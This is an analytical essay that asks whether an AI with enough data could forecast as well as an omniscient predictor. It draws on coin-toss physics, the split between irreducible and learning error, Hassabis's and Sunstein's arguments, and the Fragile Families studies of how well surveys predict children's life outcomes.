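# Could a sufficiently capable AI predict as well as an omniscient being? The argument and the problem of human complexity

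## What a perfect predictor is, and what error it leaves

An omniscient being is usually defined as one that knows everything. Philosophers and theologians have long argued over what such a being could know about the future, and since the early nineteenth century science has had its own version, an intellect that works out the future from complete knowledge of the present. Comparing AI with such a being has become a practical question, because AI systems now forecast the weather, world events and the course of people's lives, and they have tended to improve as developers gave them more data and computing power. Some writers conclude, or simply assume, that a capable enough system would predict the world about as well as an omniscient being. Others think it could not predict human lives that well, however much data it had.

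People on both sides use "perfect prediction" loosely. The term can mean at least three things, and an AI that achieved one might still be far from achieving the others.

### Three predictors

The most powerful predictor knows the future directly, without having to infer it from data and laws of nature, and is never wrong. Many religious believers have thought of God's foreknowledge in this way.

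In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that all events follow from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun. He imagined an intellect that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe, and that is vast enough to analyse it all. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain to it as the past. Unlike a being with foreknowledge, it would have to calculate the future. In this report, an omniscient predictor is a being of this kind, which knows every present fact and every law of nature and can draw every consequence from them.

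Laplace took astronomy as his model. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and correctly predicted its return in the spring of 1759. Laplace saw no difference in kind between a comet and a speck of dust, only a difference in how much people know about each. In a passage that *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes at length, he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he described. He introduced that intellect in a book about probability to show why people need probabilities, since he considered chance a name for our ignorance.

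Laplace's picture depends on determinism, the thesis that the present facts and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Whether anyone could use determinism to make forecasts is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes the two ideas and gives Laplace's passage as an example of how easily they are confused. The omniscient predictor and the being with foreknowledge give the same answers if determinism is true. If it is false, the omniscient predictor can know all the present facts and laws and still be able to give only probabilities.

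The nineteenth-century French philosopher Jules Lequier held that a being could be omniscient and still know only the odds of some future events. On his view, to be omniscient is to know necessary things as necessary and contingent things as contingent, and a future that does not exist yet is only a set of possibilities. God does not know which of them will come about, he thought, because there is nothing there yet to know. Suppose that an atom has a 30% chance of decaying within the hour and that nothing in the present settles whether it will. Then a being that knows the 30% chance knows all there is to know about whether the atom will decay. Opponents reply that "the atom will decay" is already true or already false, and that a being who cannot tell which lacks a piece of knowledge. The dispute remains unsettled. But if Lequier is right, then to predict as well as an omniscient being is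 to match its probabilities, and even that being will sometimes give a low probability to what then happens.

The third predictor, an ideal forecaster, is much more limited. It makes the best possible use of its information set, the facts available to it at the moment of the forecast, which may be few. A doctor who reasoned flawlessly from a patient's chart and everything medicine has learned about such charts would be an ideal forecaster, and she would still be wrong about many patients. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as a thing with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as you like that still has to obey the laws of physics. A superintelligence could therefore be an ideal forecaster, but the definition doesn't include knowing all the facts, and it would have to find them out to become Laplace's intellect.

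### One coin, several information sets

The coin toss is a good example of how much the information set matters, because physicists understand it well and one group of researchers has counted a very large number of tosses.

The usual yardstick for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, subtract the probability that the forecaster gave to heads, and square the result. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. Lower is better. Now suppose that an event happens in a share p of the cases that look alike to a forecaster, who gives it the probability q every time. The average score is

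p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p. So the best forecast is the true frequency, and the best score is p(1 − p).

A forecaster who does not know which face was up at the start can do no better than forecast a 0.5 chance of heads, for a score of 0.25. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) supports this with 350,757 tosses by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin, of which 175,421 (50.01%) came up heads.

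**The starting side known.** The same study tested a stranger prediction. In 2007 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Susan Holmes and the mathematician Richard Montgomery published an analysis of how a coin moves when a person tosses it by hand. Such a coin rarely turns cleanly end over end. It also spins a little about its own face, like a pizza, and the mixture makes it wobble, so that it spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up. The size of the effect depends on one angle, ψ, between an arrow sticking straight out of the coin's upper face at launch and the arrow that summarises its spin (for a wheel, this second arrow lies along the axle). For a vigorous toss that ends in the hand, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), the chance of landing same side up is

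½ + (1/π) · arcsin(cot² ψ)

for angles between 45° and 90°. At 90°, the perfect end-over-end flip, this is exactly one half. At 80° it is 0.510. At 45° or less the coin never turns over at all, although it may look as if it does.

Diaconis and his colleagues filmed 27 tosses to find the angles that people produce, and estimated the chance that a coin lands on the side it started from at about 51%. Li (2023), in *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin*, gives their figure more exactly as 50.83%. Twenty-seven tosses are little evidence for a bias of one percentage point, so a larger count was worth doing. Bartoš and colleagues found that 178,079 of their tosses, or 50.77%, landed on the starting side. The 95% interval, 50.60% to 50.94%, includes Li's figure but not the rounded 51%, which is just above it.

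The bias is real but nearly useless to a forecaster, because knowing the starting side improves the best Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.24994. Someone who hears about the bias and gives the starting side a probability of 0.6 will average 0.258, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by not knowing about the bias and forecasting 0.5.

Knowing who is tossing the coin helps a little more. The preprint by Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), under the same title, lists every participant, with same-side rates from 48.7% to 60.1%. Given the preprint's estimate of how much people differ, a forecaster who knew each person's rate would score about 0.2497. The forecaster may do worse than that because the rates change over time. The bias shrank as people practised, and the four highest rates all belong to people who made fewer than 4,000 tosses. The tossers also knew what the study was testing.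 The researchers think it unlikely that some of them influenced the result, but cannot rule it out.

**Speed and spin measured.** *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's 1986 analysis of an idealised coin, which spins cleanly end over end, meets no air resistance and does not bounce. If the coin is launched heads up at an upward speed u, it returns to the same height after a time 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it spins at a rate ω, it turns through an angle of 2uω/g in that time. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, and tails otherwise. A predictor that knows u and ω exactly therefore knows the result and scores 0.

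A machine can come close to this. Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper. He found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004).

A coin tossed by hand typically spends half a second in the air with its edge moving at 3 metres a second, according to Science News's coverage of Diaconis's work. For a coin 24 millimetres across, that is about 40 turns a second, or 20 turns in the flight. A quarter turn, or 1.25% of the total, is enough to change the result even of a toss that was heading for a perfectly flat landing. This corresponds to a difference of half a turn a second in the spin, or about three centimetres a second in the upward speed. Most tosses have a smaller margin, so their spin and speed would have to be measured more precisely. *Randomness of the tossed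 coin* (Kapitaniak, 2012) points out that the boundaries between launches that give heads and those that give tails are smooth as long as the coin does not bounce. Away from a boundary, a good enough measurement always gives the right answer. Bounces make the boundaries more intricate, so the measurements have to be better still.

The table compares the best scores for all these forecasters. The two rows for imperfect measurement assume Keller's coin, 20 turns, and bell-shaped errors whose typical size is the stated percentage.

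| What the forecaster knows | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| The starting side | 0.24994 |
| The starting side and the tosser's own rate | 0.2497 |
| The starting side and the number of turns, to within 1% | 0.21 |
| The starting side and the number of turns, to within 0.1% | 0.02 |
| The starting side and the exact speed and spin | 0 |

Every row describes the same coins obeying the same laws, and the forecaster always reasons perfectly, so extra intelligence would not improve any of these numbers. But a tenfold improvement in the measuring instrument lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.02.

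### Splitting the error in two

Most of what people want to predict about one another does not come as heads or tails. For quantities such as grades or incomes, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for on new cases:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for a rule that does worse than that. The same scale works for the coin, where always guessing the average means always saying 0.5. Knowing the starting side gives an R² of about 0.0002. Knowing the number of turns to within 1% gives 0.17, and knowing it to within 0.1% gives 0.91.

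A low R² has two possible causes, and they call for different remedies. Statisticians have long had a way to separate them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, apply it to children's futures, drawing on interviews with families whose lives other researchers had tried to predict. Write Y for the outcome, X for the recorded facts about a person, f(X) for the prediction, and m(X) for the true average outcome among everyone who shares those facts. Then

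average of (Y − f(X))² = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − f(X))²

The first term on the right, the irreducible error, measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical in the data. No rule can reduce it, because any rule must give identical people the same prediction. The second term, the learning error, measures how far the learned rule is from the best rule for those facts. The cross term from squaring is zero because deviations from each group's average cancel out within the group. The formula for the Brier score above is a special case of this split, with p(1 − p) as the irreducible error and (q − p)² as the learning error. The split holds whether the rule comes from a neural network, a social worker's judgement or a mixture of the two.

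Suppose a group consists of four children with the same family income, the same test scores and the same answers to every question in a survey at age nine. At fifteen, their grade averages, on a scale from 1 to 4, are 1.75, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.75. (The lowest and highest are real grades from the study by Lundberg and colleagues; the other two are made up.) The best single guess for all four is their average, 3.0. It misses by 1.25, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and the average of the squared errors is 0.594. This is the irreducible error, which even an ideal forecaster with this survey would make.

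If a model guesses 3.2 for all four, the average squared error rises to 0.634. The extra 0.04 is 0.2 squared, and all of it is learning error. A miss of that size is ordinary, because a modeller never sees the true average and has to estimate it from other children who gave the same answers. An average over n such children has an expected learning error of 0.594/n, which is 0.04 for fifteen children and 0.006 for a hundred. As n grows, the learning error shrinks towards zero, but the 0.594 does not change.

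The 0.594 would shrink if the survey had recorded one more fact that singled out the first child. The best guess for that child would then be 1.75, with no error. The best guess for each of the other three would be their average, 3.42, and the mean squared error across all four children would fall to 0.073. Measured against always guessing 3.0, R² would rise from 0 to 0.88. "Irreducible" error is always irreducible for a given information set, because extra information can reduce it even when the children and their grades stay the same.

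Adding facts about each child divides the data into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no questions can split one group into 1,024, and finding fifteen children for each would take more than 15,000 children. A model can use fewer if it assumes that similar groups have similar averages, but it will make errors wherever that assumption is false. Adding facts can therefore lower the irreducible error while raising the learning error, and Lundberg and colleagues warn that the total may rise or fall.

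The second catch is that the fact that singles out the first child might be an event at age fourteen, which no survey of nine-year-olds can contain. For anyone forecasting from that survey, the irreducible error is still 0.594, unless the event can be predicted from some earlier fact. In a deterministic world, Laplace's intellect could work out the event from the state of everything when the child was nine.

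A being that knows the future outright has neither learning error nor irreducible error. An omniscient predictor has no learning error, and its irreducible error comes only from chance that no knowledge of the present would remove. If the world is deterministic, as Laplace thought, that error is zero. An ideal forecaster also has no learning error, but it has all the irreducible error of its information set. Real AI systems have both kinds of error. More training cases and better methods can bring a system closer to the ideal forecaster for the facts it has, but any further improvement requires new facts.

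## The argument that enough data would match omniscience

If a forecaster can only get past its present limit with new facts, the obvious proposal is to keep supplying them. Someone who sees no natural end to this process might argue in five steps, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. Present facts fix the outcome. (This is false if the outcome depends partly on chance, as the decay of an atom may.)
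2. People or instruments can record those facts. (This is false if some of them are too small to measure, too numerous to collect or hidden in someone's head.)
3. A system can learn the rule that links the facts to the outcome. (This is false if there are too few cases to learn from, or if the rule changes afterwards.)
4. The system can compute the answer in time. (This is false if the calculation takes longer than the outcome takes to arrive.)
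5. The forecast does not alter the outcome. (This is false if people hear it and act differently, as when a forecast of a petrol shortage sends drivers to the pumps.)

If all five premises hold, the system's forecast will be right and will therefore match an omniscient predictor's. Premise 1 leaves only one possible outcome, which the omniscient predictor would name. Premise 2 gives the system the facts that decide it. Premises 3 and 4 allow the system to work out the outcome from those facts in time, and premise 5 ensures that this outcome still happens.

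Joseph Keller's idealised coin satisfies every premise of the argument. Its speed and spin determine the result, a good enough instrument could measure them, and a line of algebra links them to heads or tails. A computer can do that algebra well within the half second the coin is in the air, and announcing the prediction does not affect the coin. People disagree about how far human lives resemble that coin.

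Premise 3 requires more than it may seem to. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant argued that machine learning needs a pattern that the machine can learn and a setting that stays as it was when the machine learned it. *The Un Modeled World* (2025) calls these conditions learnable regularity and contextual invariance. The paper's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. If the champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would beat AlphaGo easily until it had retrained. The paper adds that laws also change unexpectedly, and that entrepreneurs make their living by doing things nobody expected.

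### Whom an obstacle binds

The conclusion contains two claims, that the AI would always be right and that it would do as well as an omniscient predictor. If the world contains real chance, the AI will sometimes be wrong, but it may still do as well as the omniscient predictor, which could also give only probabilities.

The earlier split of forecasting error into two parts can be extended to show this. Write S for every present fact and law, and M(S) for the omniscient predictor's forecast. The recorded facts X are only a part of S, so

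average of (Y − f(X))² = average of (Y − M(S))² + average of (M(S) − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − f(X))²

The first term on the right is the error due to chance, which the omniscient predictor has too. The middle term is the error caused by facts that nobody recorded. The last term is the learning error, which increases if the system runs out of time and gives a rougher answer. The AI matches the omniscient predictor when the last two terms are zero, however large the first is.

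Two AIs can have the same average Brier score even if only one of them predicts as well as an omniscient being. If an atom has a 30% chance of decaying, an AI that knows this probability will average 0.21, and so will an omniscient predictor. An AI that knows a coin's starting side and its number of turns to within 1% also averages 0.21, but an omniscient predictor would score 0 on the coin.

An obstacle to prediction therefore counts against parity only if it would limit the AI but not an omniscient being. Chance would limit both, so it lowers accuracy without refuting parity. The more an outcome depends on chance, the easier parity becomes. If an event had an even chance of happening and nothing in the present settled it, anyone who gave it a 50% chance would forecast it as well as Jules Lequier's God.

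This raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks human lives are unpredictable because people choose freely. If a free choice is one that nothing in the present determines, the omniscient predictor cannot foresee it either. Only a being that knew the future directly would do better than the AI.

Unrecorded facts, too few training cases and slow computers limit only the AI, because the omniscient predictor knows all the facts, laws and consequences by definition. Forecasts that change behaviour may limit both predictors or only the AI. If a man hears the forecast and is determined to do the opposite, neither predictor can tell him a correct one. If people react in a milder and more regular way, an omniscient predictor could allow for the reaction, but an AI would first have to learn it.

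### Hassabis's conjecture

Few authors defend all five premises. Heninger and Johnson describe an implicit assumption close to the conclusion, that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. One reader of their essay objected that ample room for improvement above human level is not the same as omniscience.

Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein comparing statistical formulas with clinicians. In the median study, the formulas are right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%. The formulas are still wrong in 27% of cases, and the comparison doesn't show how many of those errors an omniscient being would have avoided, so we can't tell from it how far the formulas fall short of omniscience.

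Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, and "efficiently" means, roughly, that the computing time stays manageable as the problem gets bigger.

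Hassabis bases his argument on what his own systems have done. A typical protein could fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and trying them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet proteins in the body fold within milliseconds. He infers that something in the physics guides a protein towards its shape, and that a neural network can learn what it is. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, so it needs to consider only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes for a new protein. AlphaGo dealt with the 10¹⁷⁰ positions of go in a similar way. Most of the computing happens during training, which leaves a much smaller search for each new question.

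In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis explained why he thought the rest of nature might be like proteins. He called his reason "survival of the stablest". Evolution has shaped living things, weathering has shaped mountains, and the orbits of the planets are ones that lasted. He argued that long processes like these produce structure, which a neural network could learn. But he said there may be no pattern to learn in the factors of large numbers, and that chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, could be difficult to model.

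He has since put the idea more cautiously. Speaking to James Manyika of Google in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that "maybe in the limit" a classical system could simulate or learn most natural systems. He described his systems' answers as approximate, and he suspected that some problems would remain impractical for ordinary computers to solve.

Even in its strong form, the conjecture supports only premises 3 and 4. It does not imply that anyone can record the facts, and recording them was never the difficulty in Hassabis's two best examples. A go program receives the whole board position as input. AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence, which is easy to write down and largely determines the protein's shape. Nobody has comparable data for a nine-year-old child.

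He also cites Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, which has learned from videos how liquids flow. This is impressive, but Veo only has to produce a splash that looks right, whereas a forecaster would have to say where the drops of a particular splash will land. A system could learn perfectly how water behaves in general and still lack the details about a particular glass of water needed to make that prediction.

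The argument from survival is also weaker for individual lives than for proteins. Evolution shaped the human brain over a long time, so the conjecture may well cover how people in general see, learn and feel. But a particular life happens once, and no process has tried out many versions of it and kept the stable ones. In the lecture, Hassabis listed three things that make a problem suitable for AI: an enormous space of possibilities, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. A human life has the enormous space of possibilities, but nobody has an accurate simulator of one, and a life does not minimise any known quantity as a folding protein is thought to minimise its free energy.

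### Sunstein's concession

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024) says that AI could not predict a coin flip. He says it also could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would be elected president in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He writes that the reason for such failures lies "not in randomness, but in an absence of adequate data".

Sunstein's title alludes to the socialist calculation debate, a twentieth-century dispute over whether central planners could run an economy as well as markets do. He thinks the two debates are the same in important respects. The economist Friedrich Hayek, a leading opponent of planning, conceded at the start of his 1945 essay on the subject that if we had all the relevant information about preferences and available means, "the problem which remains is purely one of logic" (quoted in Pałka 2020, *Algorithmic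 Central Planning*). He objected that no planner ever has that information.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), a summary of Sunstein's working paper, he accepts that a powerful AI with a rich enough dataset might in principle give an accurate range of probabilities even for an outcome of a complex system. The summary reports that he also concedes that an AI that could "know everything about everything" might succeed however complex the phenomenon was. But he holds that collecting or processing so much data is practically impossible, and that for some problems the range of probabilities will never narrow much. According to the publisher's description of Sunstein's *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), AI cannot always predict accurately, now or in the future.

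Taken literally, Sunstein concedes very little. An AI that knew everything, and could work out everything that followed from it, would by definition predict as well as an omniscient being. It is a much stronger claim that the laws of physics allow some machine to gather and process enough facts to come close, and a stronger one still that people could build such a machine with data they could realistically obtain. Sunstein denies that people could do it. His concession, as the summary reports it, does not settle what physics would allow.

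His examples also differ a good deal in how much data is missing. For a coin already in the air, the missing data are a few numbers that a fast enough camera might supply. In passages quoted by Conversable Economist, Sunstein says that algorithms do better than 90% of judges in bail decisions but worse than the top 10%. The best judges appear to do better because they use private information about the defendant or the circumstances. A fuller record might include some of that information, since somebody already has it. The missing data are harder to get for elections. According to Harvard Law School, Sunstein said at a talk in November 2025 that the extent of people's enthusiasm for Obama was not generally knowable because it was inside their heads. Recording it would have meant finding out what millions of people privately felt, perhaps before some of them knew it themselves.

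### Missing data or complexity

Sunstein sometimes blames chance as well as a lack of data. In the abstract of *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he already argued that algorithms fail in important cases because they do not have enough data. But he also wrote there that social interactions can depend on "random or serendipitous factors", and he left open how far more data would help. In the 2025 talk he said that success and failure often result from serendipitous factors "which no algorithm can predict". His example was Connie Converse, a singer-songwriter who was almost unknown when she disappeared in 1974. Long afterwards, a New York radio station happened to play one of her songs, a student who heard about her tracked down her brother, and a reissue of her music followed.

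This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the reason does not lie in randomness, unless "serendipitous" means only that nobody could have known, which is how Laplace used the word "chance". On this reading, the causes of the broadcast all existed beforehand, scattered among people who didn't know those causes mattered, and an omniscient predictor would have predicted it. If Sunstein means real chance instead, the omniscient predictor might have missed it too. Then the example shows that the world is hard to predict, but not that AI would do worse than an omniscient being.

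Sunstein also blames complexity. *The AI Calculation Debate* mentions the "unfathomably large number of factors" behind some outcomes and the importance of social interactions. He draws on Hayek's work on complex phenomena and uses romance as one of his examples. But he concedes that knowing everything might remove the obstacle, which it could not do if complexity were an obstacle in its own right. So his argument is best read as one about missing data, with complexity explaining why the data will stay missing.

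I think this is mostly right, but the term "missing data" can mislead, because complexity can cause a shortage of data that better sensors could not fix. Suppose that 33 yes-or-no facts about a person matter to some outcome, and that the effect of each depends on all the others. There are about 8.6 billion possible combinations, which is more than the number of people alive. A perfect record of everyone on Earth would still leave billions of combinations without a single example, because no living person has them. This undermines premise 3 as much as premise 2, but only for the AI, because the omniscient predictor knows the laws and does not need examples.

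An AI could overcome the shortage of data if the rule were simple enough. Keller's formula gives the right answer for a launch nobody has tried, because it comes from the laws of motion and needs only the speed and the spin. Hassabis is betting that most of nature has a similarly compact structure. If human lives do too, a system could learn the rule from a manageable number of people and apply it to combinations it had never met. Otherwise, it will run out of people to learn from long before it has learned the rule. Evidence from proteins can't show which possibility is closer to the truth about human lives. Better evidence would come from forecasts of real lives, and from whether they keep improving as researchers add more people and more facts about each one.

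## How well surveys predict individual lives

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers in the Fragile Families Challenge tried to predict how over a thousand American families were faring when a child in each was fifteen. The teams knew thousands of facts about every family, so the contest is a good test of premise 2, that people or instruments can record the facts that decide an outcome.

### Six outcomes and 12,942 variables

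The data came from a long-running survey, now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. An unusually large share of the children had unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the families when the child was born and again at ages one, three, five and nine. They questioned mothers and fathers, and later teachers and the children. On home visits they gave vocabulary and reading tests, weighed and measured the children, and made notes on the home and the neighbourhood. Specialists in several social sciences had chosen questions they thought mattered to how children's lives turn out.

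By 2017 the interviewers had revisited the children at age fifteen, but outside researchers did not yet have the answers. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used this gap to test predictions of life outcomes. They gave every team 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also gave the teams six outcomes at age fifteen to train their models on. The teams then predicted the same outcomes for the remaining families, and the organisers based the final scores on 1,591 families whose results no team had seen.

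Two of the outcomes were the child's average school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The others were whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had faced (such as going hungry or falling behind on bills), whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had done job training.

Nobody predicted any of them well. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. The best for the other four were 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, according to slides by Matthew Salganik and Kathryn Edin on the website of NICHD, the US government's institute for research on child health.

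An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error was about 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average grade for every child. With an R² of 0.05, the typical error is less than 3% smaller. For a yes-or-no event, a score that low means the forecasts barely distinguish one family from another. Suppose that 10% of families are evicted. If a model has an R² of 0.05 and its probabilities match the true frequencies, its forecasts will typically differ from 10% by about seven percentage points. It might give one family a 3% chance of eviction and another 17%, but it will hardly ever rate an eviction as likely. Such forecasts would have large errors for the families in which the event happened and small ones for the rest, which is the pattern Salganik and colleagues found.

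The teams used very different techniques but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth, so combining submissions helped little. Almost every team predicted poorly for the same families, especially those whose children had unusually high or low grades. The teams may have extracted all the predictive information in the survey, but they had all learned from the same 2,121 families and may have made the same learning errors.

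The contest was easier than real forecasting in that the teams could study some families' outcomes at age fifteen before predicting the others'. But it was also harder, because the organisers protected the families' privacy by leaving out genetic data and all information about where people lived. Location data might well have helped the teams predict evictions.

### Better than chance, slightly better than four variables

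According to The Regulatory Review's summary of Sunstein's argument, the models were "only slightly better" than chance at predicting what would happen in the following year. The forecasts were for six years ahead, and Salganik and colleagues use "only slightly better" in their abstract to compare the models with a simple benchmark model. The mistaken comparison with chance may have originated in the summary, since it does not appear in the abstract of Sunstein's paper.

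The benchmark used four variables chosen by an expert on families. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. To predict grades at fifteen, for example, the benchmark included how the child was doing at school at nine. An ordinary regression on these four variables did only slightly worse than the winning models and better than many of the other submissions.

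The best predictions of hardship and grades were clearly better than guessing the average, so the summary is roughly right only about the other four outcomes. The comparison with the benchmark is more useful for judging premise 2. It suggests that the survey recorded some facts that matter to a child's future, and that a forecaster could predict almost as well with a handful of them as with all 12,942.

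This may be because the other variables add little once the four are known, or because they add a good deal but 2,121 families were too few for anyone to learn how. Lundberg and colleagues show that even if an expert could narrow the list to 1,000 variables and knew that they mattered only singly or in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 separate effects.

By 2020, scholars had published more than 750 journal articles based on this survey. Salganik and colleagues ask how the field can claim to understand these families if it cannot predict what will happen to them. One of their answers is that understanding is different from prediction. A researcher can measure the average wealth gap between black and white Americans precisely and still be unable to predict how rich a particular person will be. Another is that researchers' understanding is correct but incomplete, because they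 have no theory of why lives are hard to predict.

### What the interviewers found

To look for the reasons, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed some of the families. They chose from families in three cities whose data the teams had not trained on, and they focused on grades. In each city they sorted the children into three groups by the grades the winning model had predicted. From each group they took the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others picked at random from the lower, middle and upper parts of the range between. This produced a list of 45 families. The researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families.

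Two researchers attended each interview. The one who asked most of the questions did not know how the child had done at fifteen, so they were less able to steer the conversation towards an explanation. The other, who knew, asked follow-up questions at the end.

Bella (all names are pseudonyms) had parents who finished high school, married soon after she was born and held steady jobs. Her mother remembered her as a friendly child who went to school and played. By fifteen Bella was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out. Her father had died in the meantime, after the last survey the models could use.

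Charles, who attended an online school, had a smaller disruption. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him, but during the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. The winning model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His mother stopped him from working in the basement when she found out, and he reported getting As in all his other years.

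Lundberg and colleagues call such things consequential intervening events, and count them as the first of three sources of irreducible error.

The second source is facts that already existed but nobody recorded. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour looked after Lola while she got ready for school. Her grandparents gave her health insurance and an address in the catchment area of a better school, and eventually rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could live there. The survey had no good measure of the people around her, and she averaged 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04.

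The third source is coarse measurement. At nine, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In her interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. On that question, a model could not distinguish her from any other child who chose the same option. The model predicted an average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25.

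These stories are persuasive, perhaps more than they should be. People can usually find a reason for something once they know it happened, and 40 interviews cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source. The researchers say only that the events "may have caused" the surprising grades. An event that explains one child's grades also may not improve forecasts for children in general. Some children lose a father and do well at school, so a record of every bereavement would help a model only to the extent that bereaved children, on average, get different grades from other children.

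Even advance information about a major event in children's lives can improve predictions only slightly. Suppose that 2% of children lose a parent between the ages of nine and fifteen, that their grades are half a point lower as a result, and that grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. Giving a model advance information about every death would raise its R² by 0.01. Raising R² from 0.19 to 1 would take about eighty more facts as useful as this one, all independent of one another.

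Researchers could estimate the effect of a bereavement from a survey of this size, because 2% of 2,121 families is about 42 families. Many of the events described in the interviews were rarer. One boy's landlord took an interest in the family and built a gym in their basement so that he could keep up his passion for fitness. A wealthy family from another state had mentored another child since middle school. A survey might include one such case or none, which is too few for a model to learn much from. Lundberg and colleagues looked for a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, but did not find one.

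### From six outcomes to 484

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and its organisers might have picked hard ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict nearly every suitable outcome in the same survey. They began with all the variables from age fifteen and dropped those that made no sense as targets, such as questions that only some families had to answer. This left 484 outcomes, ranging from whether a doctor had diagnosed seizures to how often the child ate breakfast on school days.

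For each outcome, the researchers trained up to 15,160 models on the facts recorded by age nine. The models were of 17 types, from simple regressions to neural networks, and each used between one and 50 variables. The best score among thousands of models is partly luck, so the researchers chose the best model using one set of families and tested it on another. They also set aside half of the families to repeat the process on them before publishing their final results.

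The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. On the outcomes also used in the Challenge, the automated procedure did about as well as the winning teams. A few outcomes were much easier to predict.

| Outcome at age fifteen | R² |
|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
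| Child's skin colour, as judged by the interviewer | 0.58 |
| Household income in the past year | 0.53 |
| Median of outcomes about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |
| Median of outcomes about the child only | 0.02 |

Height is a useful comparison because it comes from the same survey of the same children. Growth depends on many genes, diet and illness, but a tall nine-year-old usually becomes a tall fifteen-year-old, and height can be measured accurately. An outcome with complicated causes can still be fairly predictable if one earlier measurement reflects most of their effects. Lundberg and colleagues had expected exceptions of this kind. The survey had no equivalent measurement for how a child would behave at fifteen or whom they would be friends with.

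Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, which is how much a complex model improves on a simple reference forecast, in this case a regression on a single automatically chosen variable. Median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06. For height, the winning model reached an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression on the best single variable, the child's sex. But the regression also reached 0.62 when the researchers added the child's height at nine relative to other children of that age.

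Some of these poor scores are due more to the models than to the unpredictability of the children's lives. For 31% of the outcomes, the one-variable regression beat the winning model. An ideal forecaster would never do worse than that regression, because it could always make the same forecast. Apart from sampling noise, then, the winning model did worse on these outcomes because of learning error. Learning error this large is expected. A regression that uses 50 variables picked in advance and learns from about 1,700 families has a learning error of roughly 50/1,700, or 3%, of the irreducible error, which is as large as the median R². If the survey contains useful information spread thinly across dozens of variables, a model that tries to use it could lose as much accuracy to learning error as it gains from the information.

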